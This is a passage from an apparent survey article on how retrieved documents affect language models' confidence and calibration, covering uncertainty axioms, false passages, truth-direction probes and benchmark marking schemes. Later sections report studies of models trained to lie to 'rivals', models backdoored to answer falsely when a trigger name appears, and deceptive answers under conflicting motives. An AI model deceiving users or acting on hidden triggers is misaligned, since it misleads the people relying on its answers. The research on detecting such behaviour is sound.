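Without the assumption, the axioms can require opposite changes in uncertainty for the same case. Suppose a model answers 1937 from memory and changes to 1957 after reading the article about the bridge. The article supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so the model's uncertainty should fall if the article is the standard. But the true date is 1937, so its uncertainty should rise if the standard is the truth. Soudani and colleagues applied the axioms both ways, once by comparing answers with the official ones, as in the table, and once with software that checks whether a document supports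 an answer. The results were similar, as expected if most of the documents were right.

They also used the axioms to design a correction, which multiplies a model's uncertainty by

k4 − (k1 × same + k2 × old + k3 × new)

"Same" measures how well the answers with and without the document agree, "old" measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and "new" measures how well it supports the answer given with it. Each runs from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights on a separate set of questions, both to satisfy the axioms and to raise the AUROC. With the two better support checkers, k1 and k2 were 0.05, k3 was 0.90 and k4 was 1.20, so the correction depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer.

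With the best checker and the measure in the table, the correction raised Llama 2's AUROC against the official answers from 0.64 to 0.74, from 0.70 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72 on the three collections. Support from the documents is a good guide to truth when most of them are right, so the correction can improve calibration relative to the world. But it can damage that calibration when the documents are false, as it would in the bridge example. It would multiply the model's uncertainty by 0.30 if the model switched to 1957, and by 1.15 if the model kept 1937.

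### False passages and the instruction to believe them

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested models with false documents. They took questions from two collections and had GPT-4.1 mini write short passages supporting plausible wrong answers. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, a correct passage and a false passage.

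The most informative questions are those that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the false one. The model had some knowledge of the answer, and the passage overrode it. The models' uncertainty tended to be lower for these wrong answers than it had been for the right ones. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and modest in Fanar 9B, a model designed mainly for Arabic. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as the US president when it had no passage. When given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump instead, with higher scores for the words of its answer.

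A model converts those scores, called logits, into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues treated large logits as strong evidence for a token and averaged the uncertainty of the ten least uncertain tokens in each response. This average is not a probability, so it can show whether uncertainty rose or fell, but not how large the calibration error was. It also reflects the most certain tokens in a response, which may not include the name or date that matters.

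The prompt is a more serious problem for the comparison. When the researchers supplied a passage, they told the model to answer only from the sources and to say it didn't know if those were insufficient. A model that confidently repeated a false passage was following this instruction. Its low uncertainty was appropriate relative to the context, and the experiment can't show whether the model would have been more doubtful if asked what was true.

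The result still matters for anyone who uses token-level uncertainty to detect false answers. The prompt was adapted from Microsoft's documentation for building RAG systems, so some products probably use similar wording. In such a product, a low uncertainty score may just mean that the model found a clear answer in a bad document.

### Stated confidence when passages disagree

In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues measured the stated confidence of four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four question collections. The models wrote out their reasoning, then gave an answer and their confidence in it as a percentage. The researchers marked the answers against the official ones, so their results concern calibration relative to the world.

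When models were given three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary search, their average ECE ranged from 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B with one search method to 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with another. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.40. ECE was much lower on yes-or-no questions (0.17 to 0.27) than on Bamboogle (0.57 to 0.76), a set of questions that require combining several facts. Average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, so the models' stated confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

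Wikipedia is mostly accurate, so these passages probably lacked the answer more often than they gave a false one. If so, many of the overconfident answers had no support in the text, and the models were miscalibrated relative to both the context and the world.

To find out which passages caused the problem, the researchers started with one passage containing the right answer and added two written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were either false, on a related topic but unhelpful, or irrelevant. The researchers also tested each kind without the correct passage. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the four collections. Ranges cover different positions of the correct passage.

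| Passages supplied | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Correct, with two related but unhelpful | 0.14–0.15 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Correct, with two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Correct, with two false | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Related but unhelpful only | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| False only | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Llama was fairly well calibrated when a single passage settled the question. Adding two false passages raised its ECE about fivefold. The researchers checked average stated confidence for Llama and one other model on two of the collections. It was about the same with the false passages as without them, even though the models got many more answers wrong.

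Unchanged confidence can be reasonable. Suppose all the sources are independent and equally reliable, there are only two possible answers, and the reader has no prior opinion. Two sources for one answer and one for the other then give the same odds as a single source, because one source on each side cancels out. If two false passages agree with each other and one passage is true, a reader who knows nothing else could be as confident in the false answer as they would have been in the true answer after reading only the true passage.

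But the false passages did not always agree. One question asked for the home planet of the father of Maggie, a character in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gave Rigel VII, one false passage gave Blargon-7, and the other gave Omicron Persei 8. Llama noticed the conflict, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage seemed the most direct, and stated 80% confidence. With three passages supporting three answers and no good reason to prefer one, each answer deserves about a third. The passages taken together don't support Omicron Persei 8, and it isn't true, so 80% was far too high by either standard. (After the training that Liu and colleagues propose, the model stated 10%.)

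When all the passages were false, the ECE of 0.78 implies that Llama was usually very confident and usually wrong. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, its average confidence was at least 78% and its accuracy at most 22%. The AUROC of 0.42 means that wrong answers tended to receive slightly higher confidence than right ones. One would expect this if the model was more confident when it copied a passage than when it contradicted the passages and answered from memory.

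But every document in that test was false, so the 0.78 is a poor guide to how large the error would be with ordinary search results. The falling AUROC is more informative for the mixed passages, because Llama could have used the visible disagreement to lower its confidence on the harder questions but mostly did not.

These results also don't show that retrieval makes stated confidence worse overall. Liu and colleagues report that stated confidence was better calibrated with retrieved passages than without them. They suggest that passages may help a model recall related facts and identify gaps in its knowledge. But Soudani and colleagues found that retrieval often lowered the AUROC of measures based on token probabilities and samples. The two studies used different models and compared different scores, so we can't attribute the disagreement to how they measured confidence.

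### Confidence gained from irrelevant text

In the same experiments, adding irrelevant passages to a correct one raised the models' average stated confidence. Irrelevant text doesn't justify higher confidence, whether that confidence is about the text or about the world. The effect on calibration varied between models. Llama's ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.16, while the ECE of a similar model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose only from 0.11 to about 0.12.

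With only irrelevant passages, Llama's AUROC was 0.74, higher than with the correct passage alone, but this doesn't mean that irrelevant text helps. The model probably had to answer from memory, where some questions are much easier than others, and its confidence could reflect that difference. With the correct passage, it got most questions right, and the few remaining errors may have been hard to spot.

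A passage may change the model's answer or reasoning as well as its confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Shift* by holding the reasoning fixed. They took Qwen3-32B's solutions to mathematics problems, removed the last 64 tokens of the reasoning, and inserted a request for the model to rate its confidence on a ten-category scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". They then repeated the request with the same reasoning but with unrelated text before the problem.

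The model was shown solutions it had originally written without any added text. It chose "almost certain" for 62% of them when the problem stood alone, 68% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, 90% after 16,000 tokens of the plays, and 78% after a conversation about other problems. The pattern was similar when the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning, with shares of 38%, 50%, 58% and 49% in the same order. The problem and the partial solution were identical each time, so the chance that the solution was right had not changed.

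The shift is smaller than these shares make it look. Qwen almost always chose one of the top two categories, which stand for 80–90% and 90–100%. If each category is counted at its midpoint, the long Shakespeare passage raised average confidence from about 91% to 94%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model mostly wrote 98 or 99. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can change stated confidence, but the researchers did not measure calibration, so it does not show how much harm the change does.

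Rodionov and colleagues also found changes in behavior that are consistent with less doubt. When they let the model continue the shortened reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens in 46% of cases after the long Shakespeare passage and in 21% without it. Words that usually introduce a further check, such as "wait" and "but", also appeared less often with the passage. The plays didn't seem to confuse the model. Its reasoning rarely mentioned them, and when it did, it called them unrelated and continued.

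Larger and newer models also reasoned less when irrelevant text preceded the problem, and most became less accurate. On 400 olympiad problems, adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare cut gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning by half and its accuracy from 74% to 64%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. The researchers tested stated confidence only in Qwen3-32B, where it rose, so we don't know whether these models also became more confident as they became less accurate.

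### Answering when the text is not enough

A model can also express low confidence by declining to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how retrieval affects this choice. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even if that answer is false, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The article that dates the bridge to 1957 is sufficient by this definition, but the three passages about the planet in *The Simpsons* are not.

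Models declined less often when they had retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without it and 19% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, since retrieval often supplies the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text may make a model more confident. The drop doesn't confirm this, because a model could also answer more often at the same level of confidence, for example if it treats the text as a sign that the user expects an answer.

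A model that declined whenever the text was insufficient would be too cautious. The larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by combining memory with a fragment of the text, or by luck. Confidence calibrated to the context can be very low for these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals to decide when a system should answer. The first was the model's own confidence, which for Gemini and GPT was a stated probability. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, the researchers sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether its answer was correct. The second was another model's classification of the context as sufficient or insufficient. A simple statistical model used both signals to predict errors, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high.

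Combining the model's confidence with a second signal, whether the text was sufficient, raised accuracy on the questions the system answered, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma when the system answered only the questions it was surest of, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The second signal would have added nothing if the models' confidence had already taken full account of whether the text was sufficient, so in these cases their confidence did not fully reflect the context or the world. On another collection, MuSiQue, the second signal made no difference for Gemma, which answered only 18% of the questions correctly.

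### What small and older models leave open

Most of the evidence on confidence and misleading documents comes from models that are small by current standards. *NOVA* tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the tests of the five axioms used two 7-billion-parameter models, one of them from 2023. The larger models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024. Small models store fewer facts that could conflict with a false passage, and they may be worse at expressing any uncertainty as a number.

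Newer models may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. When a false passage changed its answers from right to wrong, its uncertainty stayed fairly stable instead of falling. The researchers had hoped it would rise, and this result comes from one model on one collection.

Increasing model size alone won't make sample agreement a reliable measure of confidence when a document is false. In the tests by Jeripity Venkata described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence on 99% of questions. At that rate, repeated samples would nearly always agree on the false answer, and a system that relied on agreement would report near certainty. Better models can make this measure more reliable only by resisting false documents more often.

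Stated confidence is harder to predict. The experiments with number series and office messages showed that models that reason before answering can make good use of an error rate given in the prompt, so the newest ones may also lower their stated confidence when passages conflict. However, the passages in *NOVA* came without an error rate. Luo and colleagues found that recent models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their responses to false professional documents, but did not record how confident the models said they were. A model could leave out the conflict and still state suitably low confidence, or it could mention the conflict and then state 80%, as Llama did with the planet.

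## Whether a model keeps an internal record of truth apart from the context

A model that copies the article's date for the Golden Gate Bridge, 1957, may still have some internal sign that the date is wrong. If so, developers could read that sign directly and use it as a measure of the model's confidence about the world, even when its answer and stated confidence both follow the article.

Reading an article that gives the false date 1957 does not change a model's weights, so a model that learned 1937 can still give that date in a new conversation. It is much less clear whether the model internally marks 1957 as false while the article is in its context, and whether such a mark would affect its answer. Researchers can investigate this only by inspecting a model's internal states, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models.

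### Finding a truth direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers known as activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property, such as truth, from that vector. To build one, researchers give the model many statements that they have labelled true or false, record the vector at the last token of each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

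P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

matches the labels as closely as possible. Here h is the vector, w · h multiplies each number in it by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. If each vector is a point in space, the weights define a direction along which true statements tend to lie further than false ones. Researchers call this a truth direction. A cruder way to find one is to subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones.

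A probe could learn to classify statements by itself, without relying on what the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by training probes on Llama 3.1 8B and on a copy with random weights. On held-out statements about animals, the probes had an AUROC of 1.0 with the real model and 0.50 to 0.58 with the random one. The truth directions that the probes found were more consistent in more capable models. Probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but failed in Llama 2 7B.

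However, a good score does not show that the probe detects truth. "Paris is in France" is true, most people believe it, and the model would say so if asked. A probe trained on such statements could be detecting any of these three properties. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

They also found that probes trained on bare facts distinguished right answers from wrong ones when a passage supplied the information, and faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. Because the researchers did not alter the passages to make them false, the test could not separate what the text supports from what is true, so it does not establish that a single direction covers both.

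Most probes also have only two labels, true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common probes often confidently apply one of them to statements that are neither.

### Relevant and irrelevant sentences both move the probe

If a model kept a record of truth apart from the context, we might expect to find a layer where a probe detects truth and the surrounding text doesn't affect its output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, looked for such a layer in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one example, they asked whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June, then added statements that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. They compared the probe's output for each answer with and without these statements.

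The assertions strongly affected even probes trained without them. In Llama 2 7B, one such probe gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 after assertions that supported them, and gave wrong answers 0.24 after assertions that contradicted them. Without assertions, the average over all answers was 0.50. The researchers found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and unaffected by the assertions.

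Relevant evidence should change a judgment, so this shift is not a fault in itself. But the same probe's output moved by about as much when the researchers replaced the relevant statements with random characters (1.04 times the original shift) or irrelevant statements (0.90 times). These figures count movement in either direction. Training a probe on examples that included relevant statements reduced them to 0.52 and 0.58, still a large shift for text that has no bearing on the answer.

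Schouten and colleagues also labelled some of the true statements "incorrect". A model could treat that label as correct, or ignore it and rely on what it learned in training. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B tended more than the base version to treat the prompt's assertions as true.

The direction also seems to affect the model's reasoning. When the researchers moved the representations of supporting statements towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probe's probability fell by up to about 10 percentage points for the conclusions and rose for contradicted conclusions. So the model may use these directions to combine statements in the context, which would make them a poor place to look for a record of truth that the context doesn't affect.

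### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct for half of them. They ran the model on each question paired with each answer and trained a probe on its activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factual.

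They summarised the result with a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

where the score is w · h + b, the probe's output before conversion to a probability. A positive margin means that the probe mostly ranks the factual answers higher. A negative one means that the ranking has reversed.

As a simple control, the researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer, then showed it two examples. The margin became negative. The probe may therefore have been detecting the expected answer, which is normally also the true one. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts. The resulting direction separated factual from non-factual answers whether or not the model was told to give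 opposite answers.

They then replayed two conversations as though the model had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the margin for general facts was roughly unchanged, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way, as the table of accuracies shows:

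| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The right answer to questions about subjective experience, such as "Do you experience qualia?", is open to dispute, but the chakra questions were less ambiguous. The reversal appeared in most of the layers where the probe worked at all. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent from the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to it.

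Text presented as fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. After a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested.

### A role or a changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the reversal happens because the model represents what is true for the role it is playing, rather than because the conversation changed what it believes. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A person persuaded by an argument doesn't change their mind each time the other side speaks. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies also moved the margin in the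 chakra conversation much of the way back, although it stayed below zero.

The opposite-day control fits this explanation too. In both kinds of training example, the factual answer is also what the assistant would sincerely defend, since it gives opposite answers only as a game. The probe could therefore have learned to detect what the current speaker would sincerely assert, which would differ from the truth when the speaker claimed to be a god. The experiment doesn't test this inference.

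Under either explanation, someone who relies on the probe sees a high score for a false claim. The explanations differ on what would correct the score. If the model is playing a role, changing the role might restore the earlier score without any new evidence about chakras.

These conversations also differ from a false document because the model appears in them as a speaker who has already committed to the claims, whereas someone who pastes in an article only asks the model to read it. The weak effect of stories suggests that reading alone may matter less, but the stories were openly fictional. The experiments did not include an article that presents 1957 as fact, which would fall somewhere between the conversations and the stories.

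### A reversed probe can hide a readable truth

A probe that ranks true claims below false ones does not show that the model has lost track of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt sets a hidden flag to 0 or 1, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model speaks to allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those cases can't distinguish them, and in the rival cases the two are always opposite. Therefore,

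AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A Gemma 2 9B model was trained to lie to rivals and did so every time. At its final layer, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC for truth of 0.006, while a second probe, trained on both ally and rival cases, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was fully readable from the activations, but the first probe had learned something other than truth.

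The same problem arises with documents. If every training example includes an accurate document, "true" and "supported by the document" give the same labels, and the probe may learn either. Perfect accuracy on new examples with accurate documents wouldn't show which one it learned. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B were both perfect on new ally cases but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases.

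The successful probe is limited evidence. It had about twice as many training examples as the other probe, and because the prompt states the flag's value, it may have only read a copy of the prompt. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of case still reached 1.000 in Gemma 2 9B, but only in deeper layers. The truth came from the context in both versions, whereas in the bridge example it is in the weights and the context contradicts it.

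### Signals while a false document is present

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested that situation more directly. They gave six models trivia questions with no document, a correct one, an incorrect one or an irrelevant one. To make the incorrect documents, they had a language model replace every mention of the right answer with a wrong one. The share of right answers was:

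| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 31.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 33.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

The researchers then calculated a score from the models' internals:

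score = use of the document − λ × use of memory

The first term measures how similar the model's final representation of its answer is to the parts of the document it attended to most. The second measures how much the feedforward layers, which are thought to store many facts, change the model's prediction. The constant λ puts the two terms on the same scale. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer.

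In four of the models, the score was higher with the correct document than with its incorrect version for an average of 79.2% of questions. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, it was higher with the correct document for only about 20% of questions. The researchers conclude that the activations reflect a difference that the models fail to express.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Only a strictly higher number counted as a success, and models tend to repeat a few round figures, so many of the failures may be ties. A model that gave 90 in both cases would score zero despite showing no preference for the false document. The internal score measures where an answer came from rather than whether the model represents it as true. Edited documents may also contain awkward details that make them harder to use. The test compares two versions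 of the same document, but a user usually has only one, and a difference between paired scores doesn't provide a threshold for judging it.

Asking the model for its confidence worked much better when the alternative to the correct document was an irrelevant one. Before the model answered, its stated confidence was higher with the correct document for 78.6% of questions, close to the internal score's 84.3%. The text of a document shows whether it is on topic, but not whether its date is wrong.

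Another approach is to look for the right answer itself. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva 7B, which was trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They used 25 facts and introduced a falsehood about each in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth.

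A lens is a method that converts a middle layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 25 of 29 wrong answers examined with a lens, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at least one later layer. This shows that the right answer was available, but not that the model marked it as true. For a question about who painted the *Mona Lisa*, the lens also gave high scores to the names of other painters.

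The researchers next removed the direction of the false answer from the model's activations. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. They also trained a linear probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer. Removing the probe's direction in the later layers corrected nothing and changed only three outputs. The probe's direction carried information about truth, but the model did not seem to depend on it when producing the false answer.

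### Scoring the answer in a fresh context

Researchers can also ask a model to judge an answer outside the context that produced it. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers given under pressure to mislead. One set of scenarios involved conflicting motives in fields such as healthcare and economics, without any prompt telling the model to say something false. Another language model flagged deceptive answers by reading the reasoning and comparing the answer with the known truth. The original model then saw only the question and its answer, in a fresh context, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct.

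Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash rated flagged answers clearly lower than unflagged ones. Average ratings were 0.16 to 0.56 for flagged answers, depending on the model and the set of questions, and 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged answers. A rating of 0.56 hardly indicates disbelief. In a separate test where the instructions had asked for a false answer, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B rated the resulting answers at about 0.05.

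A low rating in a fresh context shows that the model can recognise the problem once the original instructions are gone, but not that it represented the answer as false while writing it. Asad and colleagues trained probes that detected deception from the activations with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but found no evidence that this signal was active during generation. They describe the ratings as reports, not verified beliefs.

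Models can also give high ratings to their own false answers. Some models were trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a female name, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B rated their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87. But they gave these ratings in the same response as the answers, with the trigger still in the context, so the ratings might have been lower in a fresh context.

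The method works better for a false document than for a false fact learned in training, because the researcher can remove the document. The model's rating without the document is then a rough estimate of its confidence about the world. However, this rating measures what the model can recall without the document, not how it judged the document while reading it.

### Heads that switch between context and memory

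A separate record of truth would be easier to find if some parts of the model handled memory and others handled context. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier researchers identified "context heads", which promote the answer given in the text, and "memory heads", which promote the answer learned in training. Switching off one group shifted the model's answers towards the other source.

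Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division between context heads and memory heads depends on the prompt. They identified the four strongest context heads in a small Gemma model using prompts with one false sentence about a country's capital. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage, two of the four acted as memory heads. The measured effects of these two heads on the probability of the passage's answer fell from +0.13 and +0.11 to −0.17 and −0.13.

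Interventions on several heads could also work against each other. With a coherent false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. A more successful method ran the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This nearly reversed the models' preference for the passage's answer. The remembered answer could therefore still be recovered with the passage present, although no fixed set of heads stored it separately.

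Fouilhé and colleagues also applied a simpler version of the lens to models from four families to find where in the network one answer becomes clearly stronger than the other. With this method, a clear gap between the remembered answer and the one in the prompt appeared only in the second half of the network.

### What "the model believes" can mean

We can easily test whether a model knows the bridge's date, in the sense that it would answer 1937 without the article, by asking it in a new conversation. Evidence from fresh contexts and from interventions on attention heads shows that such knowledge often remains recoverable despite a misleading context.

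Showing that the model represents 1957 as false while reading the article requires stronger evidence. A probe would need training examples in which the document and the truth disagree, and it would have to work on new false documents about other subjects. One kind of disagreement isn't enough, because a direction that didn't reverse in the opposite-day control, where the model was told to answer falsely, still reversed after a conversation about chakras.

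None of these experiments establishes that the model disbelieves the article, which would also require evidence that this representation guides what the model does. In Minerva, the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. Schouten and colleagues did find an effect on later judgments, but they measured those judgments with the same direction and did not use false documents that contradicted firm knowledge.

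Calling a probe's output "the model's belief" also obscures whether the probe's score tracks the document or the truth. A probe trained and tested on accurate documents could appear perfectly calibrated to both, then give 1957 a probability of 95%.

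## How evaluations mix the two kinds of calibration

Like probes, benchmarks can fail to distinguish a model that follows its documents from one that follows the truth. If nearly every document in a test is accurate, both models can score well. If the documents are false, the score depends on which answer the benchmark counts as correct. For example, a model that reads the article dating the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge to 1957 could repeat that date or give the true one, 1937, from memory. Some widely used benchmarks would count 1957 as correct, and others would count 1937.

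### One false article under four marking schemes

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single undisputed answer. The model being tested gets no documents. Another model compares its response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference is marked incorrect even if it is hedged.

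Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has models summarise passages and tells them not to infer anything or use their own knowledge. A classifier then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the passage, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinations.

The other two tests deliberately use false documents. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) pairs school science questions with passages that a language model wrote to support wrong answers. One question is why a tree branch floats, and its passage claims that wood is magnetic. The model being tested must answer using only the passage, so "wood is magnetic" counts as correct.

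In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called RGB. For one of its four parts, they chose questions that ChatGPT could already answer, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, and replaced the answer in the documents with a false one. They warned the model that documents may contain errors, and told it to point these out and give the right answer.

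The table shows how each scheme would mark the two dates, and a refusal to answer.

| Test | "1957" | "1937" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (no article supplied) | Incorrect | Correct | Not attempted |
| Vectara's summaries | Supported | Hallucination | Left out of the hallucination rate |
| FaithEval, counterfactual part | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| RGB, counterfactual part | Incorrect | Correct, but earns no credit for detecting the error | Incorrect |

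A more helpful answer might be "The article gives 1957, but the bridge opened in 1937." FaithEval and RGB would both accept it, because each benchmark checks only whether its expected answer appears in the response. Vectara's classifier would probably flag it, since the article doesn't support 1937.

The four tests differ as much in their instructions as in their scoring, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly could do well on all of them. Quoting a score without the instructions can mislead readers. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of FaithEval's science questions correctly with no passage, but gave the expected false answer to only 47.5% when given a passage supporting that answer. Ming and colleagues describe this as a significant gap in faithfulness, since people found the expected answer 95% of the time. Someone who wanted true answers might be pleased that GPT-4o rejected so many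 false passages. Luo and colleagues used FaithEval's passages to test for true answers, and treated a model that followed the passages as misled.

On RGB, ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 89% without documents to 9% with false ones. It pointed out an error in only 7 or 8 of the 100 cases, depending on who judged. Its "error correction rate" of 57% covers only the errors it noticed, and seems to mean four right answers out of seven. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still used the benchmark because it has controlled sets of irrelevant and false documents.

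RGB also applies both standards within one benchmark. In one part, none of the documents contains the answer, and the model should decline. Chen and colleagues built those questions from news that was recent in 2023 so that models couldn't answer from memory, but newer models can. When asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, for example, a newer model could correctly answer "Norway" from memory and fail the test.

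### A bound on the difference between the two errors

Of these four tests, only SimpleQA includes a measure of confidence, but the choice of label would affect calibration error on the other three. For example, if a model gives the answer in every false passage with 90% confidence, its ECE is 0.10 when "correct" means supported by the passage and 0.90 when it means true.

In general, the two ECEs can differ by at most the share of answers on which the two labels differ. As before, sort the answers into groups by confidence. In group b, let c_b be the average confidence, s_b the share of answers that the context supports, t_b the share that are true, and d_b the share for which only one of these holds. Then

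| |s_b − c_b| − |t_b − c_b| | ≤ |s_b − t_b| ≤ d_b

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because an answer that is both supported and true, or neither, contributes equally to s_b and t_b. Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives

|ECE against the context − ECE against the truth| ≤ d

where d is the share of all answers on which the labels differ. A model that repeats every document with 100% confidence reaches this limit. If 20% of the documents are false, its ECE is 0 against the documents and 0.20 against the truth.

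If the labels differ on only 2% of answers, the two ECEs can't be more than 0.02 apart, and we can't tell from the test which kind of calibration a model has. We can then learn little from a good score about how the model handles unreliable documents, where the labels differ more often. Soudani and colleagues assumed that no documents were false, but the labels can still differ often if accurate documents don't contain the answers, because a true answer from memory is then unsupported. Joren and colleagues found that larger models often answer correctly even when the retrieved text is insufficient.

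The converse of the bound doesn't hold. Suppose a model always gives 90% confidence, the documents support all its answers, and 80% of the answers are true. Both ECEs are 0.10, but the model is underconfident that the documents support its answers and overconfident that the answers are true.

AUROC, however, can change a great deal even when d is small. Suppose 96 of 100 answers are both supported and true. Two are neither, and the model gives them its lowest confidence. The last two repeat false claims from the documents, and the model gives them its highest confidence. The AUROC is 1 when answers are scored against the documents, because both unsupported answers rank below all the others. It is 0.5 when they are scored against the truth, because two of the four false answers rank below every true one and two rank above. A test could therefore expose the problem even if the labels differ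 on only 2% of answers, but two answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

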